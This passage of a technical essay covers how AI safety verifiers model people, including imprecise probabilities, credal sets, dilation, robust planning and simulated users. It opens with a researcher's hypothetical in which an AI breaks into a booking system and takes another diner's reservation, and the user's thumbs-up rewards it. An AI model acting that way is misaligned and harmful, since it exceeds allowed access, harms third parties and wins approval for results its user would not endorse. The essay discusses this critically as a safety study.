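The same kind of error can affect the safety specification or the task objective if an AI infers them from human feedback. Dragan (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote both the kitchen and the merging studies, gives a hypothetical case in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only a confirmed table, gives a thumbs-up. A program that treats approval as evidence that the user got what they wanted will wrongly learn that the user wanted this. Dragan recommends keeping many hypotheses about people's goals open, and says this helps with accidental correlations, such as when users liked an answer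 that happened to contain emojis. It doesn't help if the feedback is consistently biased.

### When the records don't cover the plan

Swamy and colleagues also examined what a model can learn from data that lack the situation of interest. They first trained both human models on a driver alone on the road. The two models then made very similar predictions, but they differed in how those predictions changed when the robot changed its plan, which is what a planner depends on. The neural network predicted that the driver would carry on whatever the robot did, so the robot let the driver pass and merged behind. The theory-of-mind model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room.

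More data of the same sort didn't help the neural network. The researchers added recordings in which the robot drove at constant speed near the human driver, who reacted only mildly, and the robot still never tried to merge in front. Then they let the robot collect its own data and retrained the model as it went, but that failed too. Because the model predicted no reaction, the robot never did anything that would provoke one, so the new data confirmed the old prediction. The network improved only when the researchers added recordings of a robot already following the best policy. In real life nobody has such recordings in advance, although records of people merging in front of one another might work.

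In this case the error made the robot too timid, which slowed it down. If the model had wrongly predicted that drivers always make room, the robot would have tried the merge and discovered the mistake, possibly by colliding with another car. Errors that make an AI avoid a situation can therefore last indefinitely, because the AI never gets the evidence that would correct them. Experience does reveal errors that draw the AI into a situation, which helps if the system can learn from small failures, but a gatekeeper for high-stakes plans is supposed to work before the first failure.

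The two driver models show that a human model can't be judged only by how well it predicts held-out records, meaning data from the same source that the designers set aside for testing. These records contain the same situations as the training data, so a model can predict them well without having learned anything about the reaction that decides which plan is best. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that imitation models are unreliable in situations that the recorded players never reached, and that an agent that learns by trial and error will exploit this. They propose recording people with the current version of the agent from time to time and retraining the human model on those records.

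### People who change because the AI acts

Even complete records of past behavior can mislead if that behavior depended on the policies in place at the time. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 to the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Suppose the records show lower unemployment in years of high inflation, because employers hire more when prices rise unexpectedly. If a government then keeps inflation high to create jobs, people come to expect it and the extra jobs disappear. As in Goodhart's law, the relationship breaks down once policy relies on it.

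Machine-learning researchers study the same difficulty under the name "performative prediction", in which using a prediction changes the outcome it describes. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it still fits the data that appear after people start to act on it.

The warehouse cart shows how a safety check can go wrong in this way. Suppose workers get impatient with carts that keep cutting them off. If f is the fraction of meetings in which the cart crosses first, let the chance that a worker fails to yield be

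q(f) = 0.3% + 2% × f.

In the records, carts crossed first in a tenth of the meetings, so q was 0.5%, under the 1% limit. The verifier therefore approves "go", and the optimizer uses it every time because it is faster. This raises f to 1 and q to 2.3%. After the designers notice the injuries and refit the model, the verifier rejects "go" and the carts wait at every meeting. The workers calm down, and after some months a few test crossings show a failure rate near 0.3%, so the verifier approves "go" again.

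No fixed estimate of q stays accurate once the carts act on it. If the estimate is 1% or less, the carts always cross first and the true rate is 2.3%; if it is higher, they always wait and the true rate is 0.3%. Each refitted model is accurate for the period that produced its data. A safe policy exists, because q stays within the limit if carts cross first in at most 35% of meetings, but the designers need a model that includes f to find it.

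A human behavior model usually takes the form H(h | s, a), which depends only on the current situation s and the AI's current action a, so it leaves out f. A worker who has met a hundred pushy carts responds differently from one who has met none, even if s and a are the same. Designers can add the worker's recent experience to s, but then they need data on how that experience changes people. Carroll and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work, because their human model never learns during a game, while real players do.

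In the kitchen experiment, some self-trained agents kept to one route to the serving counter, even when a person was standing in the way. The players learned to move, and the researchers guess that this is why the self-trained agents did less badly with people than with the stand-in. People often compensate for a machine's bad design by adjusting to it, so a model of people that ignores this can underestimate how well the machine will work.

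In many games, though, the players barely tried to cook, and instead watched the agent or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these players, knowing their partner was an AI, wanted to see where it would break. The recordings of people playing with each other gave little reason to expect such behavior. The main analysis leaves out these 41 games. With them included, the advantage over one of the two kinds of self-trained agent falls just short of statistical significance (p = .06 instead of .01). Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but a safety case for a machine that works among people has to cover those who test its limits.

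Economists usually answer Lucas by modeling whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and deriving behavior from that. The theory of mind in the merging experiment follows this approach. Because it included a preference for avoiding collisions, it could predict a reaction that was absent from its records, but it was wrong about the driver whose preferences differed from the ones it assumed. Modeling preferences reduces the dependence on records, but designers have to know which preferences people have and whether the AI will change those too.

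### Language models in the role of people

Developers increasingly use language models to simulate users when training or testing AI assistants. Simulated users cost little and don't get tired. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted that few researchers had directly compared simulated users with people in conversation, but several have done so since.

The most useful of these studies trained assistants against simulated users and then tested them with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small language model as assistants, each with a different simulated user. The most common type of simulated user is a language model given a goal and told to role-play a human. For another type, the researchers fine-tuned the same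 language model on what real users had written in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Two other language models scored the assistant in each conversation, and the training raised that score.

Afterwards, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each had a conversation of at least five turns with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better response at every turn. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of choices in which people preferred the trained assistant to the initial one.

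| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Preferred by people |
|--|--|--|--|
| Initial | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training against the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation, but people saw no improvement. The confidence interval for its share of people's choices runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so a modest gain or loss is possible. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did better with people and won 57.3% of the choices in a direct comparison with the other trained assistant. Both assistants had the same starting point, judges and training method, so the difference between them must come from the simulated users. The judges may still explain some of the gap between simulated and real gains, because an assistant can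 learn a judge's preferences as well as a simulated user's behavior.

Suh and colleagues suggest testing an assistant with simulated users that weren't used to train it, as a practical substitute for tests with people. This revealed a weakness in the assistant trained with the role-playing user, which was nearly 10 points behind when tested with the other simulated user. But it was still 12 points ahead of the initial assistant, even though people liked the two equally. The comparison is rough, because scores and preferences aren't on the same scale and the tasks differed. Still, anyone who had used the other simulated user to decide whether the training helped at all would have concluded that it did.

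Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained with the plain version won 55.4% of comparisons with the initial assistant. Real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and instructions to act out a persona, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4%. Larger and more capable role-playing models didn't help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned model raised that assistant's win rate to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical person. If so, progress in AI won't by itself produce better models of people, and developers will still need records of real behavior.

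*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models simulating users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, all with the same AI agent. The simulated users varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent higher. An agent developed with such users gets little practice with vague, annoyed or contradictory customers, and testing it with the same simulated users won't reveal this weakness. Because many of the 31 models share these biases, averaging over several of them will remove only part of the error.

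The choice of simulated user also affects test results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that its success rate shifted by nearly 9 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user. Success rates with simulated users were also poorly calibrated against those with participants in the United States, with an error of 15.1 on the paper's measure. Nobody had chosen the tasks to suit the simulator, so the errors could be larger after optimization.

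Developers have begun to train simulated users to be difficult in realistic ways. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) describes a fairly small model trained on human conversations and then on 13 patterns of user behavior. Agents trained with it in eight environments outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held for all nine simulated users that the agents had not been trained with, which suggests that the agents learned something more general than one simulator's quirks. However, this comparison would not reveal habits that all nine simulated users share, and the assistants in the table above show that gains can carry over from one simulator to another without carrying over to people.

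### Plans that carried over to people

Teaching software offers some of the clearest successes, because a school can try a policy on many students at little risk. In 2014, Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, looked for a good order in which to present concepts in a game. To judge a candidate policy, they used records of real students and needed no simulated ones. The method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to recorded students who happened to receive the lessons that the new policy would have chosen:

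estimated score of π = average over students of R × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | history) / μ(aₜ | history)

Here R is a student's recorded score, aₜ is the lesson given at step t, π is the new policy and μ is the policy that chose the recorded lessons. The product compares how likely each policy was to give that student that series of lessons. The estimate is right on average for any fixed policy, however students learn, as long as μ sometimes chose the lessons π would choose and the new students resemble the old ones. Mandel and colleagues gave the best policies to 2,000 students. The adaptive one beat both a random order and an order designed by experts, and raised the game's achievement-based score by 32%.

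The method's weakness is that it needs a lot of data. If the old policy chose at random among three lessons at each of ten steps, only about one student in 59,000 will have received a particular series of ten. The estimate for that series then depends on very few students, and a search over many policies will tend to pick one that looks good by luck (the optimizer's curse). With a single random choice among three hints, about a third of the students will have received each hint. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) deals with this easier problem, using a tutoring system that learns which help to give after a wrong answer to a particular question. With data from a million students, the researchers could assess 43,000 such actions directly.

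The plans that worked best either didn't depend on a model of people or chose among options that many people had already experienced. The fine-tuned simulated user and the imitation model of kitchen players fall in between. Both are models that improved results with people, but they were trained on records of people doing nearly the same task. The plans that failed relied on behavior that nobody had recorded, such as a partner who plays like a copy of the AI or a user who patiently explains everything.

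A good theory can make up for missing records. Over some 50 years, attempts to compute the best order of lessons have succeeded most often with flashcards, where psychologists have detailed and well-tested theories of memory. In 11 of 14 flashcard studies, the computed order beat the alternatives. For subjects in which one topic builds on another, such as fractions, no study found a clear advantage. Many of the successes in other areas came from comparisons with a random order, which isn't hard to beat.

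Researchers in these studies usually call a policy successful if people do better with it than with some alternative. Carroll and colleagues found that their human model helped in this sense, even though it predicted real players much less accurately than simulated ones. A gatekeeper also needs to know that a plan stays within the safety limit, because a plan can beat every alternative in a trial and still exceed that limit.

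Testing each plan on several models can help find such errors in advance. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill point out in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) that researchers often use the same student model to compute a teaching policy and to predict how well it will work, which can overestimate the benefit. They propose a table with a row for each policy and a column for each of several plausible student models. A policy that does well under only one model probably depends on that model's mistakes.

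An earlier experiment with software that teaches fractions had given them reason to be careful. They had expected adaptive policies to beat a simple fixed scheme but found no significant difference. Their simulations had assumed that every student would complete 40 problems. The real students completed about 48 under the simple scheme, which gave them quick problems, and 28 or fewer under the others.

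For their next experiment, the team used the table to choose a new policy. The policy presented problems in order of how long earlier students had taken on them, quickest first, and skipped those that a student seemed to have mastered. Various student models, fitted to different groups of students, predicted gains of 0.31 to 2.23 points over the simple scheme on a 16-point test. The team then tried both policies on 220 children in fourth and fifth grade, who averaged 7.97 points under the new policy and 8.12 under the simple scheme.

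The students differed from those in the records, which may explain part of the result. The team also found that all the models wrongly assumed a problem would take as long as it had in the past. Earlier students had usually reached the quick problems late, after a lot of practice, which may be why they solved them quickly. Children who met the same problems at the start needed much longer. Although the models in the table's columns differed in how students learn, they all used the same assumption about how long students take, and the policy that ranked highest depended on those times.

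## Describing people by a set of possible behaviors

Designers who can't tell which of several models of people is correct can give the verifier all of them and have it compute a range of answers. The collection may only list things a person might do, or it may also include probabilities, in more or less detail. More detail can let more plans pass, but it also gives the designers more to get wrong and makes the model harder for others to check.

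### Possible actions without probabilities

The least detailed description of a person's behavior is a list of possible actions without probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this nondeterministic description to keep models of people readable. For the worker who meets the warehouse cart, the list might have three actions: yield, freeze in the cart's path, or walk on. A warehouse employee with no training in statistics could read this list and point out that people also step backward or stop to pick something up.

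Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that the world model gives a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier must confirm that the plan meets the specification for every behavior profile (a combination of one behavior per person). Ten workers with three possible behaviors each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 profiles, so a verifier needs a proof that covers many of them at once. Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA also allows a weaker check, in which an AI searches for the worst way the open choices could turn out but can miss it. This check ranks at Level 7 on the ten-point verification scale.

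If every behavior on the list is a definite action, the cart can never cross. "Walks on" is possible and leads to an injury, so the highest possible probability of harm is 100%. Designers could delete "freezes" and "walks on", but then the model would wrongly imply that workers always yield. A bare list works better for things people can't do, such as running faster than a certain speed, than for things they rarely do.

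The footnote avoids this problem by allowing the behaviors to be random. "Yields 95% of the time and otherwise walks on" can count as a single behavior. The list then becomes a set of probability distributions.

### Intervals and credal sets

A simple way to include probabilities is to give each action a minimum and a maximum probability. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must advance twice to reach its goal. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot arrives with a probability between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81. Designers can easily write down such intervals, and critics can dispute each number separately.

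But intervals don't capture how the probabilities of different actions are related. Suppose the designers consider three models of the worker plausible (finding good candidates is a separate problem).

| Model of the worker | Yields | Freezes | Walks on | Fails to yield |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Hesitant | 96% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Hurried | 95% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Careful | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest figure in the column | 99.9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

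Failing to yield still means an injury, so the last column also gives the probability of harm under "go", which is at most 5%. Someone who had kept only the upper limits for freezing and for walking on would have to add them, getting 3% + 5% = 8%. None of the three models gives a probability that high, because the hesitant worker rarely walks on and the hurried worker never freezes. "Go" fails the usual 1% limit either way, but it would pass a 6% limit with the set of models and fail it with the separate upper limits.

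The designers can correct this sum by also recording that the worker yields at least 95% of the time, which limits the other two actions to 5% together. But the intervals can still allow a worse case than the three models do when the designers calculate something else, such as expected harm. Suppose hitting a worker who has frozen counts as 2 units of harm and hitting one who walks on counts as 1. Of the three models, the hesitant worker has the highest expected harm, at 2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.07. The intervals also allow a worker who yields 95% of the time, freezes 3% and walks on 2%, whose expected harm is 0.08. None of the three models, nor any mixture of them, describes such a worker.

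Intervals taken from a set of models therefore err on the side of caution, since they allow for every model in the set and also for some workers outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI calls for the same kind of error where feasible, in a world model that conservatively overapproximates the effects that matter for safety. Such a model includes every one of these effects that can happen, and possibly more.

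A credal set is a set of whole probability distributions, usually closed and convex. In a convex set, every weighted average of two members is also a member, so a set built from the three models also contains a worker who is halfway between the hesitant and careful ones and fails to yield 2.05% of the time. A closed set includes its boundary, which guarantees that a highest and a lowest value exist.

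Let K be a credal set and f a quantity that depends on the outcome x, such as a cost. Then

lower expectation of f = min over P in K of Σₓ P(x) f(x)

upper expectation of f = max over P in K of Σₓ P(x) f(x)

If f is 1 when an event A happens and 0 when it doesn't, these formulas give the lower and upper probability of A. The two are linked:

upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of "not A".

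In the table, the worker has at least a 95% chance of yielding, and so at most a 5% chance of not yielding.

The expectation under a mixture of two members of the set is a weighted average of their expectations, so it always lies between them. The verifier therefore only needs to compute the expectation at the corners of the set, which here are the three original models. This shortcut doesn't work for some other quantities, such as variance, which can be highest somewhere between the corners.

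Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle shows that a set of distributions can describe preferences that no single distribution can. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colors. To match that preference, a single distribution would have to give green and blue each a probability below 1/3, but red's probability is exactly 1/3, so the three would add up to less than 1. In the matching credal set, red has a probability of 1/3 while green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3. Anyone who compares the lower probabilities would therefore choose red.

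### Weights on the members

A plain credal set does not distinguish far-fetched members from well-supported ones, which can prevent it from learning. Suppose the worker yields at 100 crossings in a row. All three models assume that crossings are independent and have fixed probabilities, so their predictions for the next crossing do not change, and the upper probability of not yielding stays at 5%. This happens even though the run had a probability of 90% under the careful model, 1.7% under the hesitant model and 0.6% under the hurried model.

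The problem is general. Gong and Meng (2017) show in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that if a set starts out representing complete ignorance, the standard way of updating it leaves it just as uninformative, however strong the data.

A weighted set of probabilities takes into account how well each model has predicted so far. Each model has a weight between 0 and 1, and the best-supported model has weight 1. After an observation, the planner multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 again. If the three models start with equal weights, 100 yields in a row leave the careful one at 1, the hesitant one at about 0.02 and the hurried one at about 0.007. The weights don't add up to 1, and the planner uses them to give less consideration to models that have predicted badly, not to average the models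 into one. Dalrymple's thesis refers to a 2012 version of this method by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung.

Weights are only as reliable as the observations behind them. If people drove the carts at walking pace during those 100 crossings, the hurried model has lost nearly all its weight because of evidence that doesn't apply to faster carts, whereas an unweighted set would still count it fully.

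### ARIA's framework for both kinds of uncertainty

Under the heading "epistemic conservatism", Dalrymple posed to theorists the open problem of finding a single mathematical framework for Bayesian (probabilistic) and Knightian uncertainty. A probabilistic model is more cautious than a deterministic one, but Dalrymple argued that two other forms of caution, nondeterminism and partiality (where a process may never produce a result), don't reduce to probability.

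Dalrymple had in mind a nonempty, closed, convex set of subprobability distributions. The probabilities in such a distribution may add up to less than 1, for example 95% for "yields" and 3% for "walks on", with 2% left unassigned. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, had worked out how to calculate with such sets for computer programs. In their version, the missing 2% is the chance that the process stops without reaching any of the listed outcomes. Adding "stop here" to the available choices never changes the set, because the set already allows for it. They also examined a harsher rule that treats any chance of stopping as certain stopping, but this discards the probability of stopping, so it doesn't suit every model.

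Dalrymple says that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel independently discovered much the same structure, motivated entirely by AI safety. They did so while developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making under Knightian uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible course of events, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might predict that workers stop when a warning light is red but leave open what they do when the light is broken. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which workers stop when the light is red.

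Partial hypotheses are useful for describing people because one can be true even when nobody can write a complete and correct model of the person. But if a partial hypothesis allows too many behaviors, few plans will pass, as with the bare list of actions.

Dalrymple asked whether the two structures could be unified, and whether the result could describe systems that combine continuous motion with chance events. ARIA funded about twenty theory projects on questions like these, partly so that designers could soundly overapproximate real applications. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project as closed and one led by Sam Staton at Oxford as active. A common framework was still a goal in May 2026, when Ammann's revised thesis listed imprecise probabilistic models among the kinds of system the programme aims to learn to verify.

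### Why the order of steps matters

Participants in ARIA's first workshop pointed out that the proposed structure has a problem, because the result can depend on the order in which one combines the pieces of a model. A variation on the cart example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the aisle has two lanes, and the cart picks one with a fair electronic coin toss. A worker coming the other way also picks a lane, and the designers have no idea how likely the left one is. Call this unknown probability p. If the cart and the worker pick the same lane, the probability of harm is 1.8%, and otherwise it is zero. If the worker chooses without seeing the cart, then

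P(harm) = ½ × p × 1.8% + ½ × (1 − p) × 1.8% = 0.9%,

whatever p is. If the worker sees the cart's lane before choosing, there are two unknown probabilities, one for each lane the cart might take. At worst the worker always ends up in the cart's lane, and the probability of harm is 1.8%. At best it is zero. Both versions contain one fair toss and one open choice, but under a 1% limit the cart passes only if the worker's choice can't depend on the toss.

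The standard method for chaining steps with convex sets of distributions always lets an open choice depend on whatever came before it. So moving the worker's choice from before the toss to after it changes the answer, even if the worker can't see the cart. This makes it hard to build a large model from parts, because two teams could join the same parts in different orders and get different bounds.

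One might simply require that order never matters. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, explain why this fails. Write x ⊕ y for an open choice between x and y, and x + y for a fair coin toss between them. Assume that a choice between two identical options makes no difference, and that one can swap the options in either kind of choice. The requirement about order is that

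(a ⊕ b) + (c ⊕ d) = (a + c) ⊕ (b + d).

From these assumptions it follows that

x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) + (x ⊕ y), because the two options are identical,

= (x ⊕ y) + (y ⊕ x), by swapping,

= (x + y) ⊕ (y + x), because order doesn't matter,

= (x + y) ⊕ (x + y), by swapping,

= x + y, because the two options are identical.

So an open choice would be equivalent to a fair coin toss. A verifier that followed all these rules would treat "the worker may yield or walk on" as "the worker walks on half the time", which would remove the Knightian uncertainty.

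Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by naming every open choice, an idea that had also come up at the workshop. Choices with the same name must turn out the same way, while choices with different names are independent. Swapping the options of a named choice now requires relabeling its outcomes, which blocks the derivation above. In the lane example, if the worker can't see the cart, the worker's choice gets one name, and the answer is exactly 0.9% regardless of the order in which the parts are joined. If the worker reacts to the cart, the choice gets two names, and the answer is 0 to 1.8%.

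They proved that the set computed with names always lies inside the set from the standard method, so the bounds are at least as tight. They also proved that treating more programs as equal would either merge different credal sets or lose the rules for joining parts. Their system does not cover processes that may never produce a result, so it answers only part of Dalrymple's question.

Names also help with a kind of safety specification that Dalrymple wanted to express, which limits the probability that an AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Checking this for the cart requires comparing "go" with "wait" while holding the worker's open choices fixed, so the model must record which choices are the same in both cases.

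However, giving two choices the same name assumes something about people. In the lane example, it assumes that a worker's preference for one lane doesn't depend on where the cart is. Tighter bounds are an improvement only if such assumptions are true. If this one is false, the verifier will report 0.9% for a plan whose real risk may be 1.8%.

Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper implements the theory as a small programming library, which rejects programs that combine two parts that accidentally use the same name. The library offers three ways to compute bounds. One of them, exact calculation, tries every combination of extremes for the open choices, which takes 2ᵏ runs for k choices, or about a million for 20. No method can avoid exponential growth in general.

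The library can also start from a guess and adjust the open choices step by step toward a worse outcome. This is much faster, but it can stop before it finds the true worst case, and in a safety check the reported risk would then be too low. In a test on larger versions of Ellsberg's urn, the method stayed accurate up to nine colors, which involve seven open choices.

Interval arithmetic, the remaining method, needs only one pass and never understates the risk. But it can treat two occurrences of the same unknown as if they were separate unknowns. In one example the true expected score is 0, but the method gives a range from −5 to 5. In the lane example, it would give 0 to 1.8% even for a worker who can't see the cart. Liell-Cock and Staton recommend it as a quick first screening. So far the library handles only discrete outcomes, while real carts and workers move continuously.

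### When learning a fact widens the set

With a single probability, if one result of a test would make harm more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. This rule doesn't hold for the range given by a set of probabilities, which can widen whichever result one observes. I. J. Good described this effect, called dilation, in 1974, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in depth in 1993.

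In the example of the worker who can't see which lane the cart takes, the probability of harm before the toss is exactly 0.9%. If the toss comes up "left", the probability becomes p × 1.8% for each value of p, so it ranges from 0 to 1.8%. If the toss comes up "right", the probability is (1 − p) × 1.8%, which has the same range. A verifier with a 1% limit therefore accepts the plan before the toss and rejects it afterward, however the coin lands. Dalrymple's thesis includes verifiers fast enough to run while the system operates. With a 1% limit, such a verifier would let every crossing start, then hand control to the backup policy as soon as it received the result of the toss.

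The calculation uses the generalized Bayes rule, which applies Bayes' rule to each member of the set and keeps the extremes:

upper probability of A given B = max over P in K of P(A and B) / P(B),

and likewise with the minimum for the lower probability.

In an example from Gong and Meng, two patients enter a trial, and a fair draw decides which of two treatments each receives. By symmetry, the chance that the first patient improves more than the second is 1/2. Once the doctors know who got which treatment, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1.

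Gong and Meng trace such cases to a relationship that the model does not specify. In the trial, this is how the treatments compare in these two patients, and in the warehouse, it is which lane the worker prefers. Randomizing cancels the effect of this unknown on average, but the effect returns once the result of the draw is known. On this view the wider range is correct, because a cart already in the left lane is not protected by the fact that it might have gone right.

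A little knowledge about people can prevent dilation. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) cites a theorem that dilation can occur only if the set includes a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. In the lane example, that is the distribution with p = 0.5. If the designers learn that workers keep left at least 60% of the time, "left" raises the range to 1.08–1.8% and "right" lowers it to 0–0.72%. The verifier would then sensibly stop the cart in the left lane and let it continue in the right one.

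Another reply is to change the updating rule. Dempster's rule, from a related theory of uncertainty, divides the largest P(A and B) in the set by the largest P(B), even if the two come from different members. Using this rule makes no difference in the cart example, because every member gives "left" the same probability of 1/2.

The rules can give very different answers when the members disagree about the evidence. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's best boxer fights the world's best wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. If the model allows any connection between the coin and the fight, the generalized Bayes rule changes the probability of heads from 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule keeps it at 1/2 and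 makes the probability that the boxer won exactly 1/2 too, although nobody has learned anything about how the fighters compare.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), motivated partly by dilation, looks for updating methods that can do the opposite and narrow the range whatever one observes. In a safety check, a rule that narrows the range without new facts about people is more dangerous than one that widens it, because it can let an unsafe plan through.

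*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) keeps the set but adds degrees of confidence in its members. The range of probabilities can still widen, but the range at the highest level of confidence effectively doesn't, although the argument for this rests partly on a conjecture. If the designers' confidence were spread evenly over all values of p, the average probability of harm would still be 0.9% after the toss. But the designers would have to justify that spread, and they adopted a set because they couldn't justify one.

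A gatekeeper can also avoid changing its verdict by approving the whole policy in advance, including the toss, and not checking again midway. Over many meetings the rate of harm is 0.9% whatever the workers' lane preference, so the approval is correct for the policy as a whole. This holds only if workers can't react to the cart's lane. If they can, the risk may be as high as 1.8% from the start, and the toss doesn't widen the range. Most people who see a cart coming will react to it, so the 0.9% figure doesn't apply to them.

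## Planning against the worst member of the set

A set of models gives the verifier a range of possible harm for each plan, so it needs a rule for turning the range into a verdict. Worst-case planning, also called robust planning, judges each plan by the member of the set under which it does worst. For a set K of models, the worst-case harm of a plan π is

W(π) = max over P in K of P(harm | π),

and the plan passes only if W(π) is within the limit.

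### Why searching harder doesn't help an unsafe plan

Write t(π) for the true probability of harm. Suppose that for every plan the optimizer could choose, K contains the way people really behave under that plan. This condition is called coverage. Then

t(π) ≤ W(π) for every plan π.

W(π) is the maximum of a set of probabilities that includes the true probability of harm, so the true probability can't exceed W(π). If W(π) is at most 1%, the true probability is also at most 1%. This holds however the optimizer found π, even if it compared a billion plans or studied the verifier's code.

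A search that uses a single model tends to find plans whose harm the model understates. Under coverage, worst-case harm never understates true harm, because the error W(π) − t(π) is never negative. In the earlier case where every plan truly causes harm 10% of the time, a check using a single noisy model passed at least one of 100 plans 90% of the time. A worst-case check with coverage would pass none, even if the search tried a million plans.

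A single model is a set with one member, so the theorem applies to it too, but only if the model is exactly right. A weighted average over several models lacks the property even when one of them is exactly right. If the true model has weight w, the average is at least w × t(π), because the other terms can't be negative. All that follows is

t(π) ≤ average harm / w.

If the true model has a weight of 10%, a plan that keeps the average probability of harm across the models within a 1% limit may still cause harm 10% of the time. An optimizer can find such plans by looking for ones that are dangerous only in models with low weight.

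If the weights are correct probabilities, the rate of harm over many separate cases will match the average, even for plans that a search has selected. This is why Smith and Winkler's correction works. But planning against the average still allows serious harm in any one case.

Designers often build K from data, so it may by chance exclude the true probabilities. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers this case. Suppose the method for building K produces a set that contains the true probabilities 95% of the time. Then the plan with the best worst-case score achieves at least that score at least 95% of the time. Searching over many plans doesn't weaken this guarantee, because whenever K contains the true probabilities, the bounds for all plans are correct at once. If engineers instead computed a separate 95% bound for each of 1,000 plans, about 50 of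 the bounds could be too optimistic, and the optimizer would tend to choose one of those plans.

The guarantee covers only the quantity the verifier bounds. If the optimizer also maximizes time saved, as predicted by a single model, it can still exploit errors in that prediction. If it does, the company loses time, but the workers are as safe as the bound implies.

### The cart with a range of workers

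Suppose the designers of the warehouse cart know only that a worker yields with a probability between 0.95 and 0.999. The optimizer can choose "go" or "wait" as before, or a new plan, "creep", in which the cart moves forward slowly and brakes if the worker doesn't yield. The brake fails 2% of the time. Under "creep", an injury requires both that the worker doesn't yield and that the brake fails, so

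W(go) = 1 − 0.95 = 5%,

W(creep) = (1 − 0.95) × 0.02 = 0.1%.

| Plan | Harm if the worker yields 99.9% of the time | Harm at 99.5% | Harm at 95% | Verdict with a 1% limit |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Go | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | Fails |
| Creep | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Passes |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The optimizer therefore chooses "creep", which is faster than "wait". With the single model of 0.995 it would have chosen "go".

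"Creep" would pass even if workers yielded only half the time, since 50% × 2% = 1%. Worst-case planning favors plans like this, whose safety depends much more on something engineers can measure on a test track than on what people do.

The calculation for "creep" multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes that the brake is no more likely to fail when the worker doesn't yield. A wet floor could make this assumption false, because it could make the wheels slide and the worker slow to step back. If the designers know nothing about the connection, they have to allow for a brake that fails only when the worker doesn't yield. The worst-case harm is then 2%, and "creep" fails. A set that covers the worker and the brake separately may therefore miss ways in which their behavior is related.

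### Plans with many steps

A robust Markov decision process extends this calculation to plans with many steps. In it, the designers give a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single transition function. Let K(s, a) be the set of distributions over the next state s′ when the AI takes action a in state s. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same idea in their formal definition of a world model, which returns a set of distributions for each state and action.

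Let V(s) be the worst-case probability that harm will eventually follow from state s under a fixed plan π. V is 1 in any state where harm has occurred and 0 where the task has ended safely. In all other states,

V(s) = max over p in K(s, π(s)) of Σ p(s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. This is a robust version of the Bellman equation, which splits a long plan into single steps by giving each state a value. To find the safest plan instead of checking a given one, the planner also minimizes over actions:

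V(s) = min over a of max over p in K(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′).

The safest plan is often to do nothing, so planners usually work with a reward R that also counts progress on the task. The minimum and maximum then change places:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + min over p in K(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) }.

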